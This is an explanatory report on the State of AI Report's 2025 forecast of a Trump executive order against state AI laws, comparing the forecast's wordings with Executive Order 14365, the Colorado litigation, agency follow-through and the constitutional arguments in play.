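# The State of AI Report's 2025 forecast of a Trump order against state AI laws

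## What did the State of AI Report predict about state AI laws?

The State of AI Report is an annual review of AI by Nathan Benaich, the founder of Air Street Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. It covers research, industry, politics and safety, and includes about ten forecasts for the following twelve months. One forecast in the 2025 edition was that President Trump would issue an executive order to ban state AI legislation, and that the order would be unconstitutional. Trump signed an order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, two months after the report came out. How closely that order matches the forecast depends partly on the forecast's exact wording, which differs between sources.

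Benaich began the report in 2018 and wrote it with Ian Hogarth until 2022. He has been the sole author since 2023, with a team to help him, according to the State of AI Report's *Full Reference for LLMs*, a summary of the project on its website. *State of AI Report 2025* (Benaich, 2025), the eighth edition, is dated 9 October 2025, and its forecasts cover the following twelve months. In his launch newsletter (Air Street Press, 2025), Benaich thanked three collaborators, Zeke Gillman, Nell Norman and Ryan Tovcimak. Gillman, the one with a background in law and policy, was a technology policy fellow at Stanford and had worked in the antitrust division of the US Justice Department, according to the deck's opening slides, which are available on a Chinese report-sharing site (Benaich, 2025, *2025年人工智能现状报告*).

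### Preemption and executive orders

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law. This displacement of state law is called *preemption*. Congress can preempt state law expressly, with a clause that forbids states to regulate a subject. Preemption can also be implied. Courts set aside a state law if nobody could obey both it and a federal law, if it obstructs the purpose of a federal law, or if federal rules already cover the whole field. Preemption always requires a federal law, and in October 2025 Congress had passed no general AI statute, so there was little federal law that could preempt state AI laws.

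An *executive order* is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, not a statute. Loeb & Loeb's *President Trump's Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework"* (2025) states that "The president does not have authority to automatically override state laws." Only Congress can pass laws that preempt them, but a president has indirect means. He can tell the Justice Department to sue a state or have agencies attach conditions to grants. He can also ask a regulator to issue new rules under powers Congress has already given it, and those rules can preempt state law if the statute behind them allows it.

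An order that simply declared state AI laws void would almost by definition exceed the president's powers, so the forecast's "ban" and "unconstitutional" are nearly a single claim. Directing federal lawyers to challenge those laws would be easier to defend in court, but it would be much less of a ban.

### The state laws of 2025

MultiState (2025), a company that tracks state legislation, counted over 1,000 state AI bills introduced in 2025. The Council of State Governments counted only 252 measures in the states and territories, apparently because it defined "AI measure" more narrowly. It also found that only 12 states had not yet enacted any AI legislation, as Government Technology (2025) reported. The subjects included chatbots, healthcare, legal liability and the most capable models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI*.

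Most of this legislation was narrow. By MultiState's account the new laws dealt mainly with particular problems such as deepfakes and fraud, and only a small fraction of the bills would have put broad duties on AI developers. The dispute over preemption has centered on a handful of wider statutes:

- **Colorado** passed SB 205 in 2024. It covers AI systems that help to make important decisions about people, for example in hiring or lending, and obliges developers and users of those systems to guard against discrimination. The state had postponed its start to June 2026.
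- **Texas** enacted a law in June 2025 that prohibits certain harmful uses of AI, such as systems built to encourage self-harm.
- **California** enacted SB 53 in late September 2025, ten days before the report came out. Large AI developers must publish their security measures, above all those against catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats. Benesch's *AI Reporter* (2025), a law firm's newsletter, described it as the first comprehensive AI safety and transparency law in the country.

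California's governor signed another law, SB 243 on companion chatbots, four days after the report's release. Benaich's team made the forecast while the country's most important state for AI was adding to its rules and Colorado's broad statute had yet to take effect.

### The moratorium and what could follow it

Congress had already tried to block state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a moratorium, a ten-year ban on enforcing them. Supporters chose a budget bill because it could pass the Senate by a simple majority, under a procedure known as reconciliation. Most other bills need 60 votes there if a minority is determined to block them. But the Byrd rule keeps provisions with no real effect on federal spending or revenue out of reconciliation bills, and a ban on enforcing state laws has no obvious effect on either. Senator Ted Cruz therefore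 recast the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money.

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium on state AI laws from the bill. Even Cruz voted to strike it, so the tally is a poor guide to how many senators opposed preemption in principle. Support for that version had collapsed by the time of the vote, and hardly anyone saw a reason to keep backing it.

Supporters of preemption could now try Congress again or turn to the president, and there were good reasons to expect him to act. The administration had made removing "burdensome" regulation a theme of its AI policy since an executive order in January 2025, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026). Later in July, with the moratorium gone, it published an AI Action Plan that, in Government Technology's summary, threatened the federal funding of states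 with "restrictive" AI laws. So well before Benaich's team published, the White House had already moved from asking Congress for a ban to using executive power, and an executive order was a small further step.

The Senate vote also made the constitutional half of the forecast more plausible. Courts scrutinize a president's actions more closely when he acts alone after Congress has refused him the power. In 1952 the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's order to seize the country's steel mills, and Justice Hugo Black noted in his opinion that Congress had considered and rejected such a power five years earlier. The parallel is loose because a failed provision in a budget bill is weaker evidence of what Congress wants than a statute is. But lawyers raised the same issue once an order against state AI laws was expected. An article in the National Law Review described the administration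 as trying to achieve by order what it had failed to achieve by legislation, and cited Fordham law professor Olivier Sylvain, who thought the order might be structurally doomed.

*Who Gets to Regulate AI in America*, an essay by Benaich's team on the State of AI Report's website, gave much the same explanation. The team thought the Senate vote had left supporters of preemption without a bill but just as keen on the idea. Several states had passed their own statutes and hundreds more bills were pending, so the team considered a conflict likely. It predicted that the administration would turn to executive action and that the courts would make the final decision.

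That essay is later commentary, not part of the forecast. It mentions an event of January 2026 and appears in the website's index of 9 July 2026, so it was written between those dates, after Trump had signed the order. Reasons that forecasters give after half of a forecast has come true deserve some caution, however sensible they are. The essay also places the 2025 report "weeks after" the Senate vote, but the gap was 100 days. This slightly changes the picture of how the forecast came about, because by October forecasters had the Action Plan as firmer evidence, whereas in early July they could only have guessed that a defeated White House might react with an executive order.

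### Two versions of the forecast

The *short wording* remains in *SOAI#10*, a prediction market on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. The market is titled "Trump issues an unconstitutional executive order to ban state AI legislation." The rule for settling bets repeats that sentence, which doesn't mention a court.

The *Supreme Court wording* appears on the project's public scorecard, the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027*. It moves the word "unconstitutional" from the middle of the sentence to the end, so that the order has to be one "that is found unconstitutional by SCOTUS" (the Supreme Court of the United States). The essay's ending, "that SCOTUS finds unconstitutional", means the same.

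Benaich's launch texts do not help to choose between the two wordings of the forecast, because he shortened everything in them. The Air Street Press newsletter gives the forecast as "Trump bans state AI laws", in a sample list that also shortens the forecast about Chinese models. Another launch text adds "(illegally)", which is slightly closer to the short wording but would fit either. The loosest version is in *The State of AI 2025* (Benis, 2025), a blog post of 16 November that reads like a retelling of Benaich's launch talk and whose byline seems to be a misspelling of his name. In that post, the administration "may attempt" to override state laws, "setting up a constitutional showdown".

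Both full versions of the forecast appear to date from the first days after publication. The creator of the Manifold market copied out all ten of the report's forecasts in October 2025, and nine of them match the scorecard word for word. The creator is unlikely to have reworded only the tenth, so the short wording probably appeared somewhere in the launch material. A personal blog post of 12 October 2025, *Summary of Current AI Status in 2025 and Predictions for 2026*, paraphrases the forecast as saying that Trump may ban state AI laws by executive order and that the Supreme Court could rule the order unconstitutional. A blogger condensing a long report has little reason to add the Supreme Court. The blogger also seems to have worked from the slides themselves, because the post contains survey figures that are missing from Benaich's newsletter, such as the 82.6% of respondents who used ChatGPT.

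The project's stated policy suggests that the Supreme Court wording is the original. The State of AI Report states on its page about forecasting accuracy that "the original wording is never edited after publication", and the scorecard offers a data file that is supposed to contain each forecast's original wording and a link to its slide. This is good evidence but not proof, because the scorecard shows at least one forecast in a revised form. A note beside a 2023 forecast about AI chip companies records that the 2024 deck had broadened it to "acquires or builds". The forecast about Trump has no such note, and there is no evidence that anyone altered it later. Perhaps one version was on the slide and the other was in the video or an accompanying text. It is unclear which version readers saw on the slide on 9 October 2025.

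### What each version requires

Both versions of the forecast require Trump to issue an executive order "to ban" state AI legislation. "To ban" could describe the order's purpose or its legal effect. No executive order can cancel a state law by itself, so the forecast would have been almost impossible to fulfill under a strict reading that required legal effect.

The wordings differ on who decides that the order is unconstitutional. The short wording names no one. An order can violate the Constitution even if no judge ever examines it, so a grader could count the forecast as correct based on legal argument alone. That makes the short wording easier to satisfy and harder to check. The Manifold market's creator avoided this problem by basing the market's outcome on the report's own grade.

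The Supreme Court wording replaces this judgment with an event that anyone can verify. The phrase "that is found unconstitutional" could describe the state legislation instead of the order, but the State of AI Report's essay clarifies that it means the order. For the prediction to be clearly correct, the Court would need "to rule against the order or its key applications". Because of the words "its key applications", a ruling against something an agency did under the order might also be enough.

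A Supreme Court ruling is still hard to get within the forecast's twelve-month limit. Someone must first suffer a concrete enough injury to bring a case, and an order addressed to federal agencies may injure nobody until an agency acts on it. A trial court then has to rule, normally followed by an appeals court, before the Supreme Court takes the case and decides it. All of this had to happen by October 2026, and Trump had not yet issued the order when the forecast was made. The Court can move quickly, and it ruled against Truman less than two months after he ordered the seizure of the steel mills. But in that case the government had taken over private companies, and the owners went to court at once. Benaich's team conceded in the essay that "litigation clocks are unkind to twelve-month predictions" and added that it had known this when it made the forecast.

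The Supreme Court wording is less likely to come true than the short one. Any order that the Court strikes down as unconstitutional would also satisfy the short wording, but many orders could satisfy it without reaching the Court. Anyone who gives odds on the forecast therefore has to say which wording they mean. Benaich similarly says that when a forecast joins two conditions, keeping both makes the later grade a test of the actual claim "rather than a looser thematic match".

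Neither version predicts a legal challenge, so a lawsuit by a state over the order, or by the Justice Department against a state, would not by itself have fulfilled either one. The "constitutional showdown" in the November blog post comes closest to predicting one, but it is a much weaker restatement of the report's claim.

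## What did the December 2025 order do, and was it a ban?

In Executive Order 14365, issued in December 2025, Trump told federal officials to sue states over their AI laws, withhold money from some states, and prepare federal rules and a statute that could displace those laws. The order itself did not cancel any state law.

### From leaked draft to signature

A draft of the order leaked on 19 November 2025, 41 days after the forecast. Reuters' *Trump considering executive order to preempt state AI laws* (2025) reported that he was considering an order to fight state AI laws through lawsuits and by withholding federal funds. The draft was titled "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy", which was blunter than the final title.

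At the same time, supporters of preemption were trying again to get it through Congress. Technology companies, backed by David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wanted a preemption clause in the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. On 2 December, House majority leader Steve Scalise told reporters that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). On 8 December, Trump announced on social media that he would sign a "ONE RULE" order that week.

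According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), the White House had held the draft back after the leak because many members of Congress, including Republicans, opposed it. Trump signed the revised version on 11 December, 63 days after the forecast. At the ceremony he said that AI developers needed "a central source of approval" (Hendrix, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*), but the order does not create one.

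The signed order differs from the draft more in tone than in substance. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025), a commentary for the legal research group LawAI, found the two virtually identical in substance. The draft had criticized both Colorado's AI Act and California's SB 53, and had dismissed catastrophic risk from AI as speculation. The signed order names only Colorado. Bullock thought this change made federal action against SB 53 probable rather than nearly certain. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), still mentioned California alongside Colorado, but it objected to "left-wing ideology" in AI models, not to safety disclosures.

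### What federal officials had to do

*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the order's official text in the Federal Register, has nine sections and just under 1,400 words. Sections 3 to 8 contain the instructions.

| Section | Who had to act | Deadline | Task | Direct effect on a state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney General | 10 January 2026 (30 days) | Set up the AI Litigation Task Force | None until a court rules against the law |
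| 4 | Secretary of Commerce | 11 March 2026 (90 days) | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | None |
| 5(a) | Secretary of Commerce | 11 March 2026 (90 days) | Declare states with listed laws ineligible for part of the BEAD broadband money | None, but the state can lose money |
| 5(b) | All agencies with discretionary grants | None | Determine whether grants can carry conditions about AI laws | None unless the state agrees not to enforce its law |
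| 6 | Chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | 90 days after the Commerce list | Open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard for AI models | None unless the FCC adopts a valid rule |
| 7 | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | 11 March 2026 (90 days) | Issue a policy statement on "truthful outputs" | None, because a policy statement is not binding law |
| 8 | Two White House advisers | None | Recommend a preemptive statute | None unless Congress passes it |

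Colorado's AI Act, by then due to take effect on 30 June 2026, shows how these provisions could apply to a real law. The order's opening section argues that the act's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" may force AI models to give false results to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups.

The Task Force could sue Colorado in federal court and ask a judge to block the act. Its sole job is to challenge state AI laws that are inconsistent with the administration's policy, which section 2 defines as "a minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI". To win, the Task Force would have to show that the act violated the Constitution or a valid federal law, because a judge can't strike down a law merely for conflicting with a president's policy. The order suggests two arguments, that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce and that existing federal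 regulations preempt them, and it allows the Attorney General to find others. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, had published a version of the commerce argument in September 2025. Colorado and the companies covered by the act would have to comply with it until a judge ruled otherwise.

Several other provisions depended on the Commerce Department's list. It had to include at least the laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and those that compel disclosures in violation of the Constitution. Bullock expected Colorado's act to be on it. A listed law would remain valid, but the department could refer it to the Task Force, and the state could lose grants. A late list could delay other steps, because the broadband notice relied on it and was due the same day, and the FCC's 90 days would not begin until it came out.

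The first funds at stake were from BEAD, a $42.45 billion program Congress created in 2021 to extend high-speed internet access. States had planned to spend part of their allocations on things other than building networks, but the Commerce Department withdrew its approval for this "non-deployment" spending in June 2025. Bullock put the total at more than $21 billion. If Colorado's act was on the list, the state would be ineligible for its share "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". This threat applied to any state with a listed law, so it was broader than the one in the Senate's final drafts of the moratorium. Bullock (2025) pointed out in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* that those drafts put BEAD money at risk only in states that accepted part of an additional $500 million.

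The order also told agencies to determine whether they could attach a different condition to other grants. States would have to refrain from enacting conflicting AI laws or, if they already had such laws, sign a binding agreement not to enforce them while the grant ran. If Colorado signed one, its act would remain law, but the state would not enforce it during that period. This is the closest the order comes to suspending a state law without a court or Congress. The sums could be large, since the federal government gives state and local governments about a trillion dollars a year, more than a quarter of it discretionary, by Bullock's account. But the state would have to agree, and the agency would need legal authority to impose the condition.

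The FCC provision is less relevant to Colorado's law, because a rule on reporting and disclosure by AI developers would leave most of the state's duties against discrimination in place. Bullock thought its likely targets were SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for the most capable models.

The FTC provision, by contrast, seems to have been written with Colorado in mind. *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Gibson Dunn, illustrates the administration's theory with a model that recommends job candidates. Under that theory, if a company adjusts the model's recommendations to comply with Colorado's act, they are no longer "truthful" and the company is deceiving its customers. Federal law prohibits deceptive business practices, so it would override the state law that required the adjustment.

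The theory treats a model's unadjusted output as the truth, which is questionable because an unadjusted model trained on biased hiring records can rank candidates wrongly. The FTC's statement could not preempt the act, but it could guide the commission's enforcement. Companies that had adjusted their models for Colorado might then have reason to worry about the FTC, so the statement would put pressure on them as well as on the state.

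Only section 8 pointed toward a true nationwide ban. It directed Sacks and the president's science adviser to draft a recommendation for a federal statute that would preempt conflicting state laws. If Congress passed such a statute, Colorado's act could lose its force without a lawsuit or the state's consent. Bullock thought Congress was far more likely not to pass one.

### Where the exceptions sit

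Section 8(b) bars the recommendation from proposing to preempt "otherwise lawful" state laws on child safety, computing and data center infrastructure, state governments' own purchase and use of AI, and "other topics as shall be determined". The leaked draft had no such exemptions. Gibson Dunn attributed their addition to intense pressure from Republican-controlled states such as Florida, which were working on their own AI laws.

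Under the order's text, these exceptions limit only the recommendation to Congress. Government Technology reported them as part of that recommendation, and Bullock noted that they do not apply to the Task Force or the funding provisions. The State of AI Report's essay on the forecast presents them as limits on the whole order and wrongly concludes that they shield child-safety and infrastructure-permitting laws from the Justice Department's lawsuits.

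The essay also wrongly lists permitting among the protected subjects. Section 8(b) protects data center infrastructure "other than generally applicable permitting reforms", so permitting is the part of data center law that the recommendation *may* seek to preempt.

On child safety, the administration offered a spoken assurance instead. "We're not pushing back on that," Sacks said at the signing, according to Hendrix. Officials may well have meant it, since child safety is popular in both parties, but a remark at a ceremony does not bind the Attorney General. Bullock also doubted that a blanket policy of leaving such laws alone would work. The category is vague, and states could present many of the laws the White House most dislikes as protections for children.

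### Comparing the order with the forecast

The forecast's term "executive order" is exactly right, and "state AI legislation" is mostly right. The order covers laws already passed and, through the grant conditions, laws that states have yet to enact. But it targets only laws that conflict with the administration's policy, and section 4 allows the Commerce Department to name state laws that promote innovation. Gibson Dunn expected that general privacy and biometrics laws would not be affected, although they also apply to AI companies.

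The word "ban" is harder to defend. Mike Masnick, editor of the technology policy blog Techdirt, criticized the New York Times, CNN and other outlets for reporting in headlines that Trump had blocked state laws. "Executive orders aren't laws. They're memos," he wrote in *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025). He pointed to the order's statement that the administration "must act with the Congress" to get a national standard. The order calls for a framework that "must forbid" conflicting state laws, but a future statute would have to impose that prohibition. The law firms Gibson Dunn and Alston & Bird (2025) accordingly told businesses to keep complying with state AI laws.

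Others thought the order could work like a ban even if it was not legally one. Adam Billen of Encode, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks and child safety, told NPR that "the chilling effect on states' willingness to protect their residents" would be huge, even if courts overturned everything in the order (LAist, *Trump seeks to preempt state AI laws via an executive order*). The timing gives this argument some weight, since the order's short deadlines fell before the end of the states' 2026 legislative sessions, as an article on the National Education Policy Center's website observed. Legislators would have to decide on new bills under the threat of a lawsuit or a lost grant, long before a court could rule on whether the threat was lawful.

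Even the order's critics disagreed about how strong that deterrent would be. Reason (2025) reported that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit that opposed the order, considered its directives largely toothless. Gibson Dunn doubted that about $20 billion spread over all the states would change many decisions, especially in California. Bullock agreed that rich states could do without the money but thought the funding provisions had more potential to affect state legislation than anything else in the order. Small, rural and conservative states need broadband funds more, and their politicians have less to gain from a fight with Trump. If Bullock is right, the order would have most affected states that had passed few of the laws it targeted.

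On 14 May 2026, Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed a law that replaced the state's AI Act before it took effect. The replacement applies only to automated tools used for "consequential decisions", drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and starts on 1 January 2027, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). This is close to what the administration wanted from Colorado, so it looks at first as if the pressure worked.

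But Colorado had its own reasons to revise its AI act. Polis had wanted changes ever since he signed it in 2024, and in May 2025 his spokesperson said he supported the proposed federal moratorium, according to Route Fifty's *States will keep pushing AI laws despite Trump's efforts to stop them* (2025). The legislature had already tried twice to rewrite the act. In October 2025, before the draft order leaked, Polis set up the working group that produced the new text, and legislators adopted its proposal almost word for word, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026). Federal pressure may have helped at the end, since the rewrite omitted a diversity provision that the Justice Department had challenged, according to Bloomberg Government's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026). Even so, it is hard to credit the order with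 a revision that began before it was issued, and Colorado still ended up with an AI law.

"Ban" therefore describes what the administration wanted for some state laws better than it describes the order Trump signed. If "to ban" in the forecast refers to the order's purpose, it fits fairly well but not fully, because the order targeted only some state laws and left any outright prohibition to Congress. If it refers to legal effect, there was no ban. Benaich's team accepted much of this in its essay, describing the order as one that "litigates rather than bans".

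## Has any court found the order unconstitutional?

No court is known to have ruled on whether the December order is constitutional. By December 2026, federal agencies had taken few actions under it that anyone could challenge in court. The best-known lawsuit connected with the order concerned Colorado's AI Act, which Colorado replaced within five weeks of the filing.

### Two kinds of lawsuit

A Justice Department lawsuit against a state AI law would not show whether Trump's order was constitutional, whichever side won. The judge would decide whether the state law is valid, and the Attorney General can challenge state laws without an executive order. Ropes & Gray described four ways for a preemption argument to reach a court, and the court examines the state law in all of them. A company can raise the argument as a defense when a state enforces the law, a company can sue state officials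 before they enforce it, another state can sue, or the United States can sue.

The predicted ruling could only come from a challenge to the order itself or to an agency's action under it. The most likely plaintiff is a state that loses federal money because of its AI law. A judge would decide whether the agency had the power to put that condition on the money, and perhaps whether the president could order it to do so.

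### Can a president do this without Congress?

As Bullock pointed out, the order does not claim to preempt any state law. This weakens the comparison with Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Truman took control of private property, whereas Trump told officials to bring lawsuits, consider rules, review grants, and withhold broadband money only as far as federal law allows. Government lawyers can argue that a president may lawfully tell officials to use powers they already have.

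In July 2025 the Supreme Court accepted much the same argument in *Trump v. American Federation of Government Employees*. It let Trump's order on large staff cuts take effect because it found that the order itself was probably lawful, but it expressed no view on any agency's plan for cuts. Anyone who sues over the AI order before an agency acts can expect a similar ruling.

States also have a favorable precedent. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled against an order from Trump's first term that denied grants to "sanctuary" cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. The court held in *City and County of San Francisco v. Trump* that only Congress could attach that condition, and that a phrase limiting the order to what the law allowed did not save it. The local governments won before they had lost any money. But they knew the order targeted them, while a state with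 an AI law cannot be sure it will lose broadband money until the Commerce Department publishes its list.

The rest of the order is even harder to challenge before an agency acts. The Task Force's existence injures no state, and a state it sues can defend its law in that case. An FCC proceeding may end without a rule to challenge. If legislators drop a bill out of fear, the order has had an effect, but they would struggle to sue over it because nobody forced them to drop the bill.

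### Do state AI laws burden interstate commerce?

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states, and courts infer from this that states may not unduly restrict such commerce, a limit known as the dormant commerce clause. The first argument the order suggested to the Task Force was that state AI laws violate this limit.

The leading case on the dormant Commerce Clause is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very tight confinement, although most of the affected farms were in other states. Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion makes it hard to strike down a state law under this doctrine unless the state deliberately favors its own businesses over out-of-state ones, which few state AI laws do.

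Supporters of preemption prefer *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a court can strike down even a neutral law if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The Court did not overrule *Pike* in *Ross*, so challengers can still rely on it. Andreessen Horowitz argued that safety laws such as New York's RAISE Act would bring little safety relative to their burden. Bullock replied that this is a policy judgment, and that judges are unlikely to substitute their own for a legislature's. The rule at issue in *Pike* governed where Arizona cantaloupes had to be packed, and the Court distinguished that rule from safety legislation.

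Companies can also argue that one state's rules end up governing products everywhere. Ropes & Gray noted that courts have rejected this argument against state laws on internet content. The firm thought the states' position might be stronger for AI models because companies can more easily offer a different version in each state. The commerce argument therefore looks weak against the best-known AI laws, though it could defeat a law that exempted local developers.

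### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits a government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. In *Zauderer* (1985) the Supreme Court allowed states to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in advertising. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) it ruled against a California law that made pregnancy centers tell clients about state-funded abortions. A duty to publish security procedures, as in California's SB 53, is probably closer to *Zauderer*, although such procedures are not advertising. A law that made a developer describe its model as biased would be easier to challenge.

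The First Amendment could also create legal problems for the administration. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in comments to the FTC (EFF, 2026) that the commission's policy on "truthful outputs" would make it the judge of which AI answers are accurate enough. In *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter expected companies to object to vague terms such as "objectivity" and to being told how to describe their models. The firm thought the FTC would probably respond that the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial statements.

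### Conditions added to grants

Congress may attach conditions to the money it gives states, but the Supreme Court requires those conditions to be clear when a state accepts the money. In *Pennhurst* (1981), the Court said Congress could not surprise states with retroactive conditions. In later cases, it required conditions to relate to the program's purpose and barred Congress from pressuring states so strongly that it amounts to compulsion.

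The broadband threat could be challenged on each of these points. Congress set a formula for dividing the BEAD money, and the Commerce Department allocated it in June 2023, two and a half years before the order. The order asserts that conflicting AI laws threaten the spread of broadband, but Bullock found that connection hard to take seriously. In November 2025, a federal court in Rhode Island rejected a similar maneuver, the Transportation Department's attempt to make states help with immigration enforcement in return for grants. The court held that the department lacked authority from Congress, had acted arbitrarily and had violated the Constitution's Spending Clause.

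BEAD is a harder case for the states. Congress exempted BEAD decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for arguing that an agency acted arbitrarily. It also told courts to uphold those decisions unless they result from corruption, fraud or misconduct. States could reply that these protections do not cover a decision that Congress never authorized, but courts rarely accept that argument. Bullock gave the states "at least a decent chance". A state could also win on the statute alone, and the court might then never rule on the constitutional question.

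### How far the two commissions can preempt

The Communications Act allows the FCC to preempt state rules that keep companies from offering telecommunications services, but an AI model isn't a telecommunications service. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, found in May 2025 that the FCC can preempt state rules on a communications service only if it has jurisdiction over that service, according to Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025). Bullock reported that even Lawrence Spiwak, a lawyer who supports preemption, called the attempt to stretch the act to cover AI "a Quixotic exercise in futility". Courts have also become less willing to accept an agency's broad reading of an old statute.

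The FTC has authority over companies that deceive customers, so its argument is more plausible. But the argument requires a state law that forces companies to deceive people, and such a law is hard to find. A company that adjusts its model to avoid discrimination can tell users it has done so, in which case it probably hasn't deceived them. The FTC could instead argue that state laws obstruct the purpose of the federal act. As far as Bullock could tell, the commission had never used the act to preempt state civil rights or consumer protection laws.

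### The Colorado case

The Justice Department set up the AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026, one day before its deadline, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that generally opposes business regulation. The task force's first apparent opportunity to act came on 9 April, when xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser in the federal district court in Colorado to block the state's AI Act. On 24 April the Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side. This was the first time the federal government had joined a lawsuit against a state AI law, according to PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026).

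The Justice Department's complaint rested only on the Equal Protection Clause, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg noted in *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). It used neither of the arguments that the order suggested. Colorado's act required companies to prevent their products from having unequal effects by race or sex, even unintended ones, but it exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity. The Justice Department (2026) argued that both features were unconstitutional. It may have chosen this approach because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the Attorney General join important private equal protection suits. The choice also let the department avoid an argument about interstate commerce that it might well have lost.

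It is unclear whether the Task Force was behind the Justice Department's decision to join xAI's challenge to Colorado's AI law. The department's announcement quoted the heads of its Civil Rights and Civil Divisions and did not mention the Task Force. The department did not answer a reporter's question about the connection, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

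On 27 April Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung suspended enforcement of the act until two weeks after a decision on xAI's planned request for an injunction, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser had jointly asked the court to suspend deadlines in the case, and Weiser had promised not to enforce the act for the time being, so Chung did not need to decide whether the act was constitutional.

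On 14 May, Governor Polis signed the replacement law, which dropped the duty the department had challenged. It is unclear how xAI's suit formally ended, but the repeal left the court little to decide. Even if xAI had won completely, the court would have ruled on Colorado's act, not Trump's order.

The Justice Department sided with xAI again in August, in the company's suit against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that generate fake nude images of real people. This time it filed a statement of interest, which gives a court the government's opinion without making the government a party, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). In both known cases, the department joined a dispute that xAI had started. A second Justice Department task force on AI, announced in November, instead coordinates the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving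 AI, as Dille (2026) reported in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.

### What the agencies did

The Commerce Department missed its 11 March deadline for the list of "onerous" state laws. It still had not published the list in June, according to the Washington Legal Foundation, and there is no sign that it has since.

The department's broadband agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), also postponed its notice on which states would lose BEAD money. Its head, Arielle Roth, said on 6 March that the agency needed more time to study comments. In June she told a House subcommittee to expect guidance on the remaining funds "this summer", according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). On 3 September NTIA instead announced a new round of construction projects and left other uses of the money to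 later guidance. Broadband Breakfast reported in *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026) that this later guidance will also have to name the states excluded because of their AI laws.

States were still waiting at the end of September. In early November they received lists of locations for the new construction round, starting a process that should take nine months, according to *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations* (Neenan, 2026). California disputed the terms of its BEAD funding that month, but over net neutrality and telephone service.

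No state is known to have lost broadband money because of an AI law. NTIA has delayed the leftover money for states with strict AI laws and for states with none, so no state can easily show that its law cost it money. That has postponed the lawsuit most likely to test the order. States may still feel pressure, since Bullock thought even a delay in funding could discourage some from regulating. But the Associated Press reported in June (Levy, *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*, 2026) that lawmakers of both parties were regulating AI anyway.

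The missing list also postpones the FCC's deadline for opening a proceeding. The commission's chairman, Brendan Carr, promised to open one and said "We're open-minded on where that goes," according to FedScoop. It is unclear whether he has. The FCC asked in September 2025 about preempting state AI laws, as part of an inquiry into obstacles to building communications networks, but that was before the order, so it was not action under it.

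The FTC got further, releasing a proposed policy statement on 1 July 2026, almost four months late, after a 2–0 vote. The commission argued that a company may break federal law if it secretly steers a model toward goals its users would not expect, even if it does so to comply with a state law. Its main example was Colorado's replacement law, because developers might still be liable when their customers use a product in a discriminatory way. The FTC took comments until 31 July, and it is unclear whether it has adopted a final version. A court would probably consider a challenge to a proposal premature.

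### Who has sued over the order?

No state or advocacy group is known to have sued over the December order itself. Its opponents have mostly written to the agencies instead. On 17 December 2025, 22 states and the District of Columbia told the FCC that it lacked authority over state AI laws, in a filing published by the California Attorney General's Office (2025). The states included Tennessee and Utah, so the opposition was not purely Democratic. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, EPIC (2026), filed comments at the FCC in December and January, and in July it urged the FTC to withdraw its policy statement. No judge rules on these filings, but they could become useful later if an agency makes a final decision and opponents challenge it in court.

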